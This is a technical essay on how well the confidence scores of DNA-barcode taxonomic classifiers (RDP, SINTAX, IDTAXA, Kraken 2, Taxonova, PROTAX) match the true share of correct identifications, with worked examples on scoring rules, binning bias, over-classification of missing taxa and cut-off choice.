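| Base uncertainty | the score from giving every identification the overall share right | 0.1875 |

The Brier score is 0.0225 − 0.0025 + 0.1875 = 0.2075. Recalibration can remove the first term. If the agency replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.55 with 0.70, the score falls by 0.0225 to 0.185. The resolution, 0.0025, is small because the shares of correct identifications, 80% and 70%, are both close to the overall 75%. Giving every identification a probability of 0.75 would score 0.1875, which is better than the classifier's original 0.2075.

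The same correction lowers the log loss from 0.649 to 0.556. About three quarters of that improvement comes from the group at 0.95, whereas the two groups contribute equally to the drop in the Brier score. Log loss rises steeply for confident mistakes, so it suits an agency that most wants to avoid them.

Neither score measures calibration alone. The *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, cautions that a classifier can have a lower Brier score than another despite being worse calibrated, if its resolution is much better. For example, of the classifiers compared earlier, the one that gives every moth a top probability of 0.40 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. The one that gives 0.99 and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.098.

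Scoring only the reported taxon can also make comparisons between classifiers misleading. A program that divided its probability equally among the 10,985 species in the Finnish library would have a top probability of about 0.0001 and would almost never be right, so its Brier score would also be about 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. A fair comparison requires scoring the whole list of probabilities. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for all the taxa, giving a score between 0 and 2. The program with equal probabilities then scores about 1. For the orchard moth's list of 0.62, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.06, the score is 0.21 if the moth is species A and 0.99 if it is B.

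Log loss for the whole list of candidate taxa depends only on the probability assigned to the true taxon, and is infinite if that probability is zero. This happens whenever a classifier that lists only species in its reference database receives a sequence from a species missing from it.

### Bins can hide errors or create them

Kängsepp and colleagues report that analysts usually choose 10, 15 or 20 bins but have no consensus on the number. Some make the bins equally wide, and others put the same number of identifications in each. The choice can greatly change the ECE.

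*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the error measured with bins is never greater than the true calibration error. Averaging within a bin lets probabilities that are too high cancel others that are too low, as in the single-bin calculation above. For any fixed set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

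They also tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a neural network that named 64.3% of the images correctly. They split 50,000 further images into three sets: 20,000 to recalibrate the network, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and 25,000 to measure the remaining error. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. Their measure is the square root of the average squared gap, but they found the same pattern with the ECE.

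Small samples, by contrast, inflate the estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 test sequences probabilities close to 0.90, and the analyst divides them into ten bins of 100. By chance, the share of correct classifications in a bin will typically differ from 0.90 by two or three percentage points. The ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so it will average about 0.024 instead of zero. With 50 bins of 20 sequences, it will average about 0.05.

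*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this upward bias by simulation. The simulations used test sets of 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, with probabilities distributed like those of a real image classifier. Across a million simulations with 15 equally wide bins, the ECE was systematically well above zero. For imperfectly calibrated models, the ECE could be too high or too low, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width.

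More data don't solve the problem if the analyst narrows the bins as the sample grows. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues proved that if the number of observations per bin stays bounded, the binned error of a perfectly calibrated classifier never falls to zero, however large the sample, whereas their cumulative measures do.

One remedy, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance alone would produce:

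corrected squared gap = (*p*_b − *s*_b)² − *s*_b(1 − *s*_b) / (*n*_b − 1).

In the two-group example, the corrected gaps average 0.0187 instead of 0.0225. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the number of test items needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it. However, the correction deals only with chance, so it can't recover errors that have cancelled within a bin.

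To choose the number of bins, Roelofs and colleagues suggest starting with two bins that hold equal numbers of predictions and adding more until a bin with higher probabilities has lower accuracy than the one before it, then going back one step. This assumes that true accuracy never falls as the probability rises. To test whether better estimates lead to better decisions, they used each estimate to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Their estimate led to the same choice as a more elaborate reference calculation in seven cases, compared with three for the ordinary ECE.

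Kängsepp and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the number of bins for calculating expected calibration error (ECE). They showed that calculating ECE amounts to fitting a recalibration rule to the test data and measuring how far the rule moves the probabilities. Using too many bins therefore overfits the test data, just as an overly flexible classifier overfits its training data.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure calibration error without bins, by how much recalibration improves a score. The best possible recalibration rule lowers the Brier score by exactly the score's calibration part, as in the earlier drop from 0.2075 to 0.185. The best rule for real data is unknown, so they fit one on all folds but one, measure the improvement on the remaining fold, repeat this for every fold and average the results. No fitted rule can beat the best one, so on average the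 estimate is never higher than the true calibration error, though a single estimate can be too high by chance.

The main advance is to extend this method to the absolute error that the ECE is meant to measure. For that error, the fitted rule only has to classify each probability as too low or too high. The analyst then averages the outcome minus the probability where the probability is classed as too low, and the probability minus the outcome where it is classed as too high. In the example, both averages are 0.15. On test problems with a known true error, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 methods for yes-or-no predictions and the most accurate of five for predictions with several classes. The same paper proves that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

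### What 1,000 test sequences can show

Somervuo and colleagues tested PROTAX with 1,000 sequences for each group of organisms and attributed small departures from the diagonal to sampling error or flaws in the model. If a classifier is right 75% of the time, the share right among 1,000 independent test sequences has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, so chance can explain departures of roughly 2.7 percentage points either way (a 95% interval). This is precise enough for a useful test of mean calibration.

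A test of one probability level is much less precise. If 100 of the 1,000 sequences have probabilities near 0.90, the standard error for that group is 0.03. If the classifier is right for 90 of them, its true accuracy at that level could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, so it could be making about 16 mistakes per 100 identifications instead of 10.

For cumulative plots, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give the amount of wandering to expect from a perfectly calibrated classifier. They first calculate

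σ = √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*)) / *n*,

where the sum covers all *n* test sequences. In large samples, the greatest distance between the difference line and zero averages about 1.25σ. With 1,000 probabilities near 0.75, this is 0.017, or 17 identifications. With probabilities near 0.95, it is about nine identifications. Smaller departures than these are no evidence of miscalibration.

Testing the identifications at one probability separately can be more sensitive than using the greatest distance. For the 100 sequences of the two-group example, a calibrated classifier would have a greatest distance of 0.048 on average and would reach the observed 0.075 about one time in ten, so the observed distance is weak evidence of miscalibration. But if the probabilities of 0.95 were right, the classifier would get 40 or fewer of the 50 sequences in that group right less than once in a thousand tests. A laboratory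 that plans to act on identifications above a certain probability should therefore test those identifications separately.

Large samples can also reveal errors that look negligible on a plot. In the first Finnish test, BayesANT's average probability at species level was 0.82, and its accuracy was 85.2%. With about 6,900 test sequences, the standard error is at most 0.005, so the gap of 0.03 is roughly seven times what chance would typically produce. The underconfidence is probably real, although it would make little difference to most users.

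These figures assume the outcomes are independent. Sequences from one species often have almost the same barcode, so the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. Suppose a test has ten sequences from each of 100 species, and the classifier gets either all ten right or all ten wrong for each species. The 1,000 sequences then carry no more information than 100 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.014 to 0.043.

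The bootstrap can allow for this. The analyst draws many new test sets from the original, at random and with replacement, and recalculates the calibration error for each. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 such draws to obtain their intervals. With DNA barcodes, the analyst should draw whole species instead of single sequences, so that related outcomes stay together.

### Why calibration for each taxon is out of reach

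The Finnish library has 34,624 sequences for its 10,985 species, or about three per species. If a species has only one sequence, its own probability cannot be tested, because using that sequence as the query removes the species from the library. A species with two sequences allows one test, whose outcome is either right or wrong.

To check a probability of 0.80 to within ten percentage points, an analyst needs about 60 queries that received 0.80 for the same species, and few of the 10,985 species could supply that many. Checking every species would take more than 650,000 queries at that one probability level.

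Kumar and colleagues define an error that averages the squared gaps of the separate classes, and they measured it on images with ten classes. With thousands of species, such an average isn't useful because it is bound to be small. The probabilities for each query sum to one, so the absolute gaps for all the species add up to at most 2. Averaged over 10,985 species, that is at most 0.0002, however bad the classifier is.

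The definition allows some classes to count more than others. The agency could put all the weight on a few quarantine pests and collect enough sequences to test those. It would also need sequences from the pests' harmless relatives, in roughly the proportions found in its traps, because most moths given a 0.23 probability of being species B should belong to other species.

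## Confidence scores that are not probabilities

Most classification software attaches a confidence score to each name it reports, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100%. The score is meant to show how reliable the identification is, but it need not be a probability. Some popular scores count votes in repeated trials, and others measure similarity. Readers who treat these scores as the chance that the identification is correct can badly misjudge its reliability, especially when the query comes from a taxon missing from the reference database.

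### Votes from repeated trials

For bacteria, the RDP classifier of the Ribosomal Database Project has long been a standard tool. Wang, Garrity and colleagues (2007), in *Naïve Bayesian Classifier for Rapid Assignment of rRNA Sequences*, describe how it works. The program splits the query into all its overlapping eight-letter "words". For each genus *G* in the library, it estimates the chance that a member contains a given word *w*:

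P(*w* | *G*) = (*m* + *P*_w) / (*M* + 1),

where *M* is the number of reference sequences for the genus, *m* is the number of those that contain the word, and *P*_w is roughly the word's frequency in the whole library. The program multiplies these chances over all the words in the query and picks the genus with the highest product.

If every genus is equally likely beforehand, dividing each product by the sum of the products gives a probability for each genus. Wang and colleagues discard these probabilities. The multiplication treats the words as independent, but each letter of DNA appears in up to eight overlapping words. Suppose one letter favours genus G over genus H by two to one, which on its own gives G a probability of 0.67. Counted eight times, it gives odds of 2⁸ = 256 to one, or a probability of 0.996.

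The RDP classifier gets its confidence score from a bootstrap. It draws one eighth of the query's words at random, finds the genus that best matches them, and repeats this 100 times. The score for a genus is the number of trials in which it is the best match, and the score for a family is the sum of its genera's scores.

SINTAX is a simpler program with a similar score. In each trial it draws 32 words and picks the reference sequence that contains the most of them. drive5's *Naive Bayesian Classifier algorithm*, a web page by SINTAX's developer, argues that this counting works as well as RDP's formula, and that the formula is only an indirect way of finding the reference with the most words in common.

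*raxtax* (Wahl, Koutsovoulos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random trials with a calculation. For each reference sequence, it calculates the chance that the sequence would be among the best matches for a random sample of the query's words. It then rescales these chances to sum to one and adds them within each genus, family and higher group. Wahl and colleagues state that the results show how the references rank against each other and are not strictly probabilities. They also point out that the results depend on the library's make-up. If a query is equally unlike every reference, a family that supplies half the references will score about 0.5. The program therefore also reports two numbers that measure how far the scores depart from those expected for such a query.

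### How 95 trials can agree on the wrong species

Suppose the orchard moth belongs to a species missing from the library, and the laboratory has sequenced 237 letters of its barcode, which contain 230 overlapping words. The closest reference, from species A, differs from the moth at 10 letters. The next closest, from species B, differs at the same 10 letters and at two more. If the differences are well spaced, each one changes eight words:

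| Words in the moth's sequence | Number |
|---|---|
| In both A and B | 134 |
| In A only | 16 |
| In neither | 80 |

Only the 16 words found in A alone can separate the two species. In a trial that draws 32 words, the chance of drawing none of the 16 is (214 / 230)³² ≈ 0.10. Species A wins the other 90% of trials and about half of the ties, so it wins about 95 trials out of 100. The classifier assigns the moth to species A with a score of 95%, although the moth belongs to neither species. Running more trials would not correct this, because every trial uses the same sequence and library.

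The score would be the same if the moth matched A perfectly and differed from B at two letters. The bootstrap measures how consistently the query's words match one reference better than the others, not how close the best reference is. Here A differs from the moth by 4.2%, far more than the 0.25% typical within a moth species.

Murali, Bhargava and Wright (2018) report an extreme case in *IDTAXA*. They gave several classifiers artificial 1,000-letter sequences made of short repeats, such as ACACAC. RDP and SINTAX often assigned these to a genus with a score of 80% to 100%. A sequence of repeated ACs contains only two different eight-letter words, so a genus that happens to contain both can win nearly every trial.

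The bootstrap does capture the uncertainty that comes from having too few letters. Wang and colleagues removed each of 5,014 bacterial sequences from their library in turn and classified it with the rest, using either the nearly full-length gene or a short piece of it:

| Bootstrap score | Share right, nearly full length | Share right, 200 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| 90–94% | 66.4% | 90.1% |
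| 80–89% | 69.2% | 83.0% |
| 70–79% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| 60–69% | 46.2% | 64.6% |
| 50–59% | 34.7% | 55.7% |

The scores for 200-letter pieces are close to calibrated, but scores below 95% are far too high for the longer sequences. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors on short pieces may reflect a lack of data, in which case different samples of words will favour different genera, whereas most errors on long sequences probably come from mistakes in the taxonomy, which resampling the query cannot reveal. This affected relatively few identifications, since 97.5% of those for the longer sequences scored at least 95%. The table also pools all ranks, including the easy ones. It leaves out genus assignments for the 453 genera with only one sequence, so it does not show how queries from missing genera would score.

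### Scores that measure similarity

Murali and colleagues designed IDTAXA to avoid naming sequences whose taxa are missing from the reference data. It also runs 100 trials, but its score depends on both how often a taxon wins and how well it matches the sequence. Words that occur in few taxa have more weight. A taxon's score is the total weight of the matching words in the trials it wins, divided by the greatest weight possible.

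For a sequence as short as the moth's, IDTAXA draws about 13 words per trial. If all words had equal weight, species A would score about 53% with 10 differences and about 80% with a perfect match. IDTAXA's default cut-off is 60%, so it would name the species only with the perfect match. This score is an improvement on counting wins, but the 80% measures agreement between sequences, not the share of such identifications that are correct.

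Kraken 2, a fast program that classifies DNA from whole genomes as well as from barcodes, scores similarity more directly. It looks up each short subsequence of the query in an index that lists the lowest taxon shared by all the genomes containing that subsequence. The confidence score is the share of the query's subsequences that support the reported taxon. The default minimum score is 0.

This share depends heavily on the library. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of database choice and confidence score*, ran Kraken 2 on simulated mixtures of 20 bacterial genomes with five libraries. With Minikraken, which keeps only 5% of the subsequences in the standard library, Kraken 2 classified nothing once the required score exceeded 0.4. With the GTDB genome library, it still classified 24% of the sequences at a required score of 1.0. A correct identification can therefore get a low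 score because the library is sparse.

### Softmax scores from neural networks

A neural network for classification gives each taxon a raw score *z*, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*_K)).

The softmax converts raw scores of 6, 3 and 1 into 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. Raw scores of 1, −2 and −4 give the same result, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a network gives low raw scores to a query that resembles nothing in the library, the softmax discards this information, and the top confidence score can still be close to 1.

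A recent example is *Taxonova* (Kakabra, Patel and colleagues, October 2026), which classifies ribosomal genes with a chain of networks, one for each rank from domain to species. Its confidence score is the softmax output for the chosen taxon, capped at the score of the rank above. If the species network outputs 0.95 and the genus score is 0.70, the species also gets 0.70. The cap keeps a species from scoring higher than its genus, but it doesn't make either score an accurate probability.

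Taxonova's training also pulls its scores away from probabilities. Networks often learn by minimising log loss, which is strictly proper. Kakabra and colleagues multiply the log loss by (1 − *p*)^2.5, where *p* is the probability given to the true taxon, so that common and easy taxa don't dominate the training. This "focal loss" is not a proper scoring rule. With two equally weighted taxa, if one has a true chance of 0.90, the network minimises its expected loss by giving that taxon about 0.67. Overfitting tends to push the outputs the other way, so only a test on held-out data can show whether a Taxonova score of 0.80 is too high or too low.

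### The limit on closed classifiers

A closed classifier can name only the taxa in its library. Suppose 20% of the agency's queries come from missing species, and a closed classifier names a species for every query. All the names it gives to that 20% are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. If its average score is 0.92, then

average score − accuracy ≥ 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12,

and the classifier must be overconfident by at least 12 percentage points. This holds for any closed classifier that names every query, however good its algorithm. The true gap is usually larger, because some of the other names will be wrong too. If the classifier is right for 90% of the queries from species in the library, its accuracy is 72% and the gap is 20 points.

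Edgar (2018), in *Accuracy of taxonomy prediction for 16S rRNA and fungal ITS sequences*, gives the same limit in general form. If *K* of *N* queries belong to taxa in the library, the share named correctly can be at most *K* / *N*. Edgar estimated that 60% of the bacterial clusters in a human gut sample and 79% of those in a soil sample came from genera missing from RDP's training library of the time. A program that used this library and named a genus for every cluster could have been right for at most about 40% of the gut clusters and 21% of the soil clusters.

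Lowering all the scores until their average equals the accuracy restores mean calibration, but it can't make a closed classifier calibrated for each taxon. For every query, the probabilities of the species in the library sum to one, so their averages over all the queries also sum to one. But only 80% of the queries belong to those species, so at least one species must have an average probability above its true share.

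### Misclassification and over-classification

Many programs avoid the limit on accuracy by leaving some queries unnamed. Their mistakes are then of two kinds. Misclassification means giving the wrong name to a query whose true taxon is in the library. Over-classification means giving any name, at the rank in question, to a query whose true taxon is missing. Edgar measures each as a share of the queries for which that mistake is possible:

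misclassification rate = wrong names for queries from known taxa / all queries from known taxa,

over-classification rate = names for queries from missing taxa / all queries from missing taxa.

"Known" here means present in the library. Edgar tested about 20 methods and settings on sets of queries that differed from the library by set amounts. For genera identified from a short region of 16S called V4, the average rates included these:

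| Method and cut-off | Known genera named correctly | Known genera misclassified | Known genera left unnamed | Missing genera over-classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% | 100% |
| RDP, 50% | 65.6% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| RDP, 80% | 51.3% | 5.2% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| SINTAX, 80% | 43.8% | 1.1% | 55.1% | 7.3% |

Even when names required a bootstrap score of at least 80%, RDP assigned names to about one in seven queries from genera missing from the reference data. How much this matters depends on how many such queries a sample contains.

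Murali and colleagues tested the same weakness on real sequences from a laboratory mixture of 20 bacterial genera. They removed all 20 genera from the library, so any genus a program assigned was an over-classification. IDTAXA assigned a genus to 0.01% of the 14,072 sequences, while six other programs at their usual cut-offs did so for 3.8% to 26.7%. With the complete library, however, IDTAXA found only 14 of the 20 genera, and the best programs found 17.

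In a more recent comparison, Wahl and colleagues held out a random tenth of a fungal library at a time and calculated an F1 score, which falls with both wrong and missing names, at every cut-off. RDP, SINTAX and raxtax performed about equally well. IDTAXA's score dropped quickly once the cut-off approached 25% to 50%, because it left so many sequences unnamed. The F1 score doesn't measure calibration, so the comparison doesn't show whether names given 80% confidence by any of the programs were right 80% of the time.

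Bayer, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Taxonomic Classifiers in Marine Vertebrate eDNA Studies*, tested over-classification by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the families from marine vertebrate libraries and then classifying 100 bacterial sequences, none of which should get a name. With complete libraries, no program named any of them. After the removals, four programs based on naive Bayes, the method behind RDP, named some despite cut-offs of 0.95 to 0.97. The worst of these, a classifier from the QIIME 2 software package, named a median of 52.5 of the 100 sequences as marine vertebrates when 70% of the families were missing from a COI library.

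Even with a complete library, Kraken 2 at its default setting gave species names to 22 of 27 sequences from a group of closely related snappers, and 12 of those 22 names were wrong. Bayer and colleagues describe Kraken 2 as often overconfident.

The Taxonova study suggests that newer networks haven't solved the problem. Kakabra and colleagues removed 200 species from the library, retrained or re-indexed eight classifiers, and set each cut-off so that half the sequences from the remaining species went unnamed. At that setting, Taxonova over-classified 1.7% to 4.3% of the sequences from the removed species, depending on the gene region. When they removed up to 2,000 species, its average rates were 3.1% to 8.7%. In both tests, the eight-year-old IDTAXA had lower rates than Taxonova in all four regions of the 16S gene. Taxonova had the lowest rate only on a much longer stretch that spans several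 ribosomal genes.

### The 0.8 cut-off

The practice of accepting identifications that score at least 80% began with RDP. Wang and colleagues used 80% as the default in an online tool for comparing samples, without deriving it from a target error rate. The recommended cut-off for sequences under 250 bases is 50%, which *Factors That Affect Large Subunit Ribosomal DNA Amplicon Sequencing Studies* applied to fungi. *A Bayesian taxonomic classification method for 16S rRNA gene sequences* (2017) later used RDP's cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.5 for two other classifiers, although each computes its score differently. Taxonova's default for species is also 0.8.

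A cut-off of 80% is the lowest score accepted, not the share of accepted names that are right, and most accepted names score well above it. In Wang and colleagues' test, about 98% of the names accepted at this cut-off were right for nearly full-length sequences, compared with about 90% for 50-base fragments. The error rate among accepted names was therefore several times higher for the fragments, even though the cut-off was the same.

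Edgar concluded that a cut-off of 80% was reasonable for RDP and SINTAX but not clearly better than 50%. On the V4 region, SINTAX identified genera more accurately at 50% and species more accurately at 80%. The best cut-off also depends on which mistakes matter more. The agency might accept some false alarms to avoid missing a pest, whereas researchers surveying rare species might prefer fewer but more reliable names.

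Kakabra and colleagues advise against carrying a fixed cut-off from one gene region or library to another, because the same Taxonova score doesn't mean the same thing in each. On one small set of 16S sequences, Taxonova with a species cut-off of 0.7 left 55.7% of the sequences from known species unnamed, while RDP with a cut-off of 80% left 5.8%. They recommend holding out part of the reference library and choosing the cut-off that leaves a desired share of sequences unnamed. They call this calibrating the threshold, but it controls only how many sequences go unnamed and doesn't make the scores match the share of correct identifications.

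### What a tuned cut-off can do

Many users need only a good ranking, and such scores can provide one. Suppose the agency wants no more than 2% of its reported names to be wrong. It can classify 1,000 held-out moths, sort them by score, and find the lowest cut-off above which at most 2% of the names are wrong. This works whether the score is a probability, a count of votes or a measure of similarity. If every score were squared, a cut-off of 0.90 would become 0.81 and accept the same moths. Murali and colleagues relied on this when they compared programs at cut-offs where each named the same share of known sequences, instead of at equal scores.

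The scores often rank identifications usefully. In RDP's test on 200-letter pieces, the share of correct identifications rose steadily from 55.7% in the lowest score band to 98.2% in the highest. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Using the RDP Classifier to Predict Taxonomic Novelty*, found that RDP was more than 97% accurate for sequences of at least 250 letters from taxa in its library, then tested how well scores like RDP's separate new taxa from known ones. A laboratory that only has to decide which names to report may therefore not need calibrated probabilities.

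A tuned cut-off, however, is tied to the mixture of queries used to tune it. Edgar's average rates for RDP give a rough idea of how much the mixture matters. If those rates stayed the same while the share of queries from missing genera changed, the share of reported genus names that were right would be:

| Queries from missing genera | Right, with a cut-off of 50% | Right, with a cut-off of 80% |
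|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% | 85% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% |

A laboratory that tuned its cut-off only on sequences from known genera would expect 9% of its names to be wrong at the stricter setting. In a poorly studied region where half the queries came from genera missing from the reference database, 28% would be wrong. Tuning on held-out data gives the right error rate only if the proportion of sequences from missing taxa is about the same in those data as in the samples.

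## Learning probabilities from withheld reference sequences

A classifier can use held-out sequences to set a cut-off, and also to estimate how often queries with a given similarity to the library belong to a referenced species, a known species without references, or a taxon nobody has listed. PROTAX learns its probabilities this way, by withholding reference sequences to imitate the gaps in a library and fitting a formula that turns similarity into probability. An earlier model from the same group estimated only the chance that the best BLAST match was the true species, whereas PROTAX gives every possible outcome a probability.

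### Dividing the probability at each branching

PROTAX starts at the root of the taxonomy, where the query has a probability of 1, and works down. At each node it divides the node's probability among the known branches and one extra branch, which stands for everything the taxonomy lacks at that point. A family's probability, for example, goes to its known genera and to an "unknown genus". The method is multinomial regression, a standard way to predict which of several outcomes will occur:

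P(branch *i*) = *w*_i exp(*z*_i) / Σ_j *w*_j exp(*z*_j), where *z*_i = *β*₁*x*_i1 + … + *β*_m*x*_im.

The *x* values are predictors, such as the similarity between the query and the references in a branch. PROTAX learns from data the coefficients *β*, which set how much each predictor counts. The weight *w* is 1 for each known branch. For the unknown branch, it is the expected number of missing branches, which Somervuo and colleagues also set to 1 because they had no better information.

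The formula resembles the softmax, except that the unknown branch's score *z* is always 0 because all its predictors are zero. Low scores for all the known branches therefore leave more probability for the unknown one, whereas an ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

The original PROTAX paper illustrates this with a genus of three known species. Species A and B have references and C has none. The score is 0.1 for C, and −2 + 8 × similarity for A and B. Suppose one query has a similarity of 0.70 to A and 0.40 to B, and another has only 0.30 and 0.20:

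| Branch | exp(*z*), first query | Probability | exp(*z*), second query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 36.60 | 0.87 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| Species B | 3.32 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Species C, no references | 1.11 | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Unknown species | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Species A ranks first for both queries, but the second has a 49% chance of coming from C or from a species missing from the taxonomy.

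These coefficients are only illustrative. Real barcodes from different species of one genus are often more than 90% similar, so a useful rule has to be much steeper. With a coefficient of 8, a fall in similarity from 0.99 to 0.94 multiplies the odds of A against the unknown branch by exp(−0.4), or 0.67. With a coefficient of 100, it multiplies them by exp(−5), or 0.007. The right steepness depends on how much barcodes vary within and between species, so PROTAX has to learn it.

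The version of PROTAX that uses BLAST has two similarity predictors for each branch with references, the highest similarity and the mean. The mean helps because one mislabelled reference can produce a perfect match but changes the average much less. PROTAX can also use another classifier's output as a predictor. All nodes at the same rank share their coefficients, so the formula treats 97% similarity to a beetle genus the same as 97% similarity to a moth genus.

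The sequences used for fitting may themselves carry wrong names. PROTAX allows for this with a mislabelling probability *q*, which it estimates together with the coefficients:

P(label is *y*) = *q* × prior(*y*) + (1 − *q*) × P(*y*).

P(*y*) is the product of the branch probabilities leading to outcome *y*, and the prior is the probability of *y* before anyone looks at the DNA. Suppose P(*y*) is one in a billion for a training sequence's labelled species. Without *q*, the log loss for that sequence would be 20.7, and fitting would distort the coefficients to reduce it. With *q* at 0.1 and a prior of 0.005, the label has a probability of at least 0.0005, so the loss is at most 7.6. Li and colleagues explain that PROTAX sets *q* to zero when it classifies a new query, because the user wants the true species rather than the name someone might have given it.

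The product of branch probabilities also shows at which rank the uncertainty arises. *PROTAX-fungi* (Abarenkov, Somervuo and colleagues, 2018) gives the output for a fungus from plant roots in Greenland. Its most probable class has a probability of 0.801, the order and family 0.800 each, the genus 0.753 and the species, *Cenococcum geophilum*, 0.668. Most of the uncertainty is in the choice of class, where another class has a probability of 0.197. If other evidence confirmed the most probable class, the species probability would rise to 0.668 / 0.801, or 0.83.

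### Imitating the gaps

To fit the coefficients, PROTAX needs queries with known answers, including queries from species that the library lacks. Real sequences from such species are unavailable by definition, so PROTAX makes substitutes from the references it has. It first draws an outcome from the prior and then arranges the library to match:

| Outcome to imitate | Sequence used as the query | What PROTAX withholds |
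|---|---|---|
| A species with references | one of its sequences | that sequence only |
| A named species without references | one sequence from a close relative | all the relative's sequences, but not its name |
| An unknown branch | one sequence from a known branch of the same node | the whole branch, including its name |

Suppose PROTAX draws species A, which has four reference sequences. It compares one of them with the other three and the rest of the library, and the best match will probably be very close. To imitate a missing species, it might take the same sequence but withhold all four from the library, so that the best match comes from another species. To imitate an unknown genus, it removes every sequence from that genus. After thousands of such cases, the regression can estimate how often a best match with, for example, 97% similarity comes from the right species.

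If a species has only one sequence, PROTAX uses the nearest species that has at least two. In small libraries, the same sequences recur often. Somervuo and colleagues drew 5,000 training cases for an order of Finnish fungi, but only 994 were distinct.

The query has to be withheld because otherwise every training query would match its own species perfectly, and the regression would learn to treat any imperfect match as a sign that the species is missing from the references. New sequences often differ from their references by a letter or two, so PROTAX would place many sequences from well-known species in the unknown branch.

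PROTAX fits its coefficients by Bayesian inference, but the prior is so broad that it has almost no effect, and classification uses only the single most probable set of values. In practice, this means fitting the coefficients by minimising log loss on queries absent from the library. Held-out prediction is therefore part of training in PROTAX, whereas for most classifiers it is only a check on the finished model.

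The regression also has a useful mathematical property. If *q* is zero, the best-fitting coefficients satisfy this equation for every predictor *j*:

Σ *x*_j of the true branch = Σ Σ_i P(branch *i*) *x*_ij,

where the outer sums run over the training queries. One predictor simply marks the branches that have references. For that predictor, the left side counts the queries that truly came from such branches, and the right side adds up the probability given to them. The two must be equal. Another predictor does the same for known branches without references, and the unknown branch gets what remains. So if 100 of 1,000 training queries at some rank come from unknown branches, the fitted probabilities for "unknown" at that rank add up to 100.

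PROTAX therefore gives each kind of gap the right average probability, but only for the mixture of cases in the training data. The equation doesn't ensure that the probabilities are right at 0.60 and at 0.95 separately. For that, the formula must also correctly describe how probability changes with similarity.

The user chooses the mixture of cases. In the original paper, every branch under a node is equally likely, including the unknown one, so in a family with two known genera, each of them has a probability of one third, as does an unknown genus. Under this rule, 37% of the 5,000 cases for the Finnish fungi imitated taxa missing from the taxonomy, and another 22% imitated known species without references. Somervuo and colleagues (2017) instead made 100 of every 1,000 cases unknown, spread evenly over the ranks. Neither the 37% nor the 10% is an estimate of how many unknown taxa the samples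 contain.

The choice of prior can change the result substantially. Suppose PROTAX was trained on data in which 10% of the queries came from unknown species, and it gives the orchard moth a probability of 0.20 of belonging to one. If the true share in the traps is 50%, and similarity otherwise behaves as it did in training, the odds should be nine times as high, which raises the probability to 0.69. Somervuo and colleagues call this choice probably the most critical and most difficult one for the user, and recommend repeating the analysis with different priors, such as the one that favoured Finnish fungi.

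### Simulated families and Finnish fungi

Simulation offers a rare chance to test PROTAX on queries that truly come from missing species. Somervuo and colleagues generated artificial barcodes 300 letters long for a family of ten genera, each with ten species. In the basic setting, each letter had a 5% chance of mutating between the family's ancestor and a genus, 2% between genus and species, and 1% between species and individual. They varied these conditions in eight settings, with five runs of 100 test sequences in each. For comparison they ran RDP and TIPP, a program that places the query on an evolutionary tree. The percentages of correct answers were:

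| Setting | TIPP | RDP | PROTAX with BLAST | PROTAX with BLAST and TIPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every species has references | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 2. Genera and species differ little | 94.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| 3. Half the species lack references | 87.6 | 74.8 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| 4. As 3, with 20% of labels wrong | 69.4 | 62.6 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| 5. As 3, with 50% of labels wrong | 49.0 | 48.4 | 80.0 | 86.8 |
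| 6. As 3, with 51 species missing from the taxonomy | 86.0 | 62.0 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| 7. As 3, with uneven mutation rates | 76.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 90.4 |
| 8. Settings 4, 6 and 7 combined | 38.2 | 34.2 | 55.8 | 76.2 |

PROTAX's 87% in setting 5 is impressive with half the labels wrong, but it includes correct answers that didn't name a species. Half the species had no references, and for those the correct answer was "a species of this genus without references".

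Sharing coefficients reduces accuracy in Setting 7, where some genera vary more than others and the same similarity therefore means different things for different genera. The BLAST version's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. Its probabilities remained essentially unbiased, so they must have fallen too. TIPP does not assume equal mutation rates, and adding its output raised accuracy to 90%.

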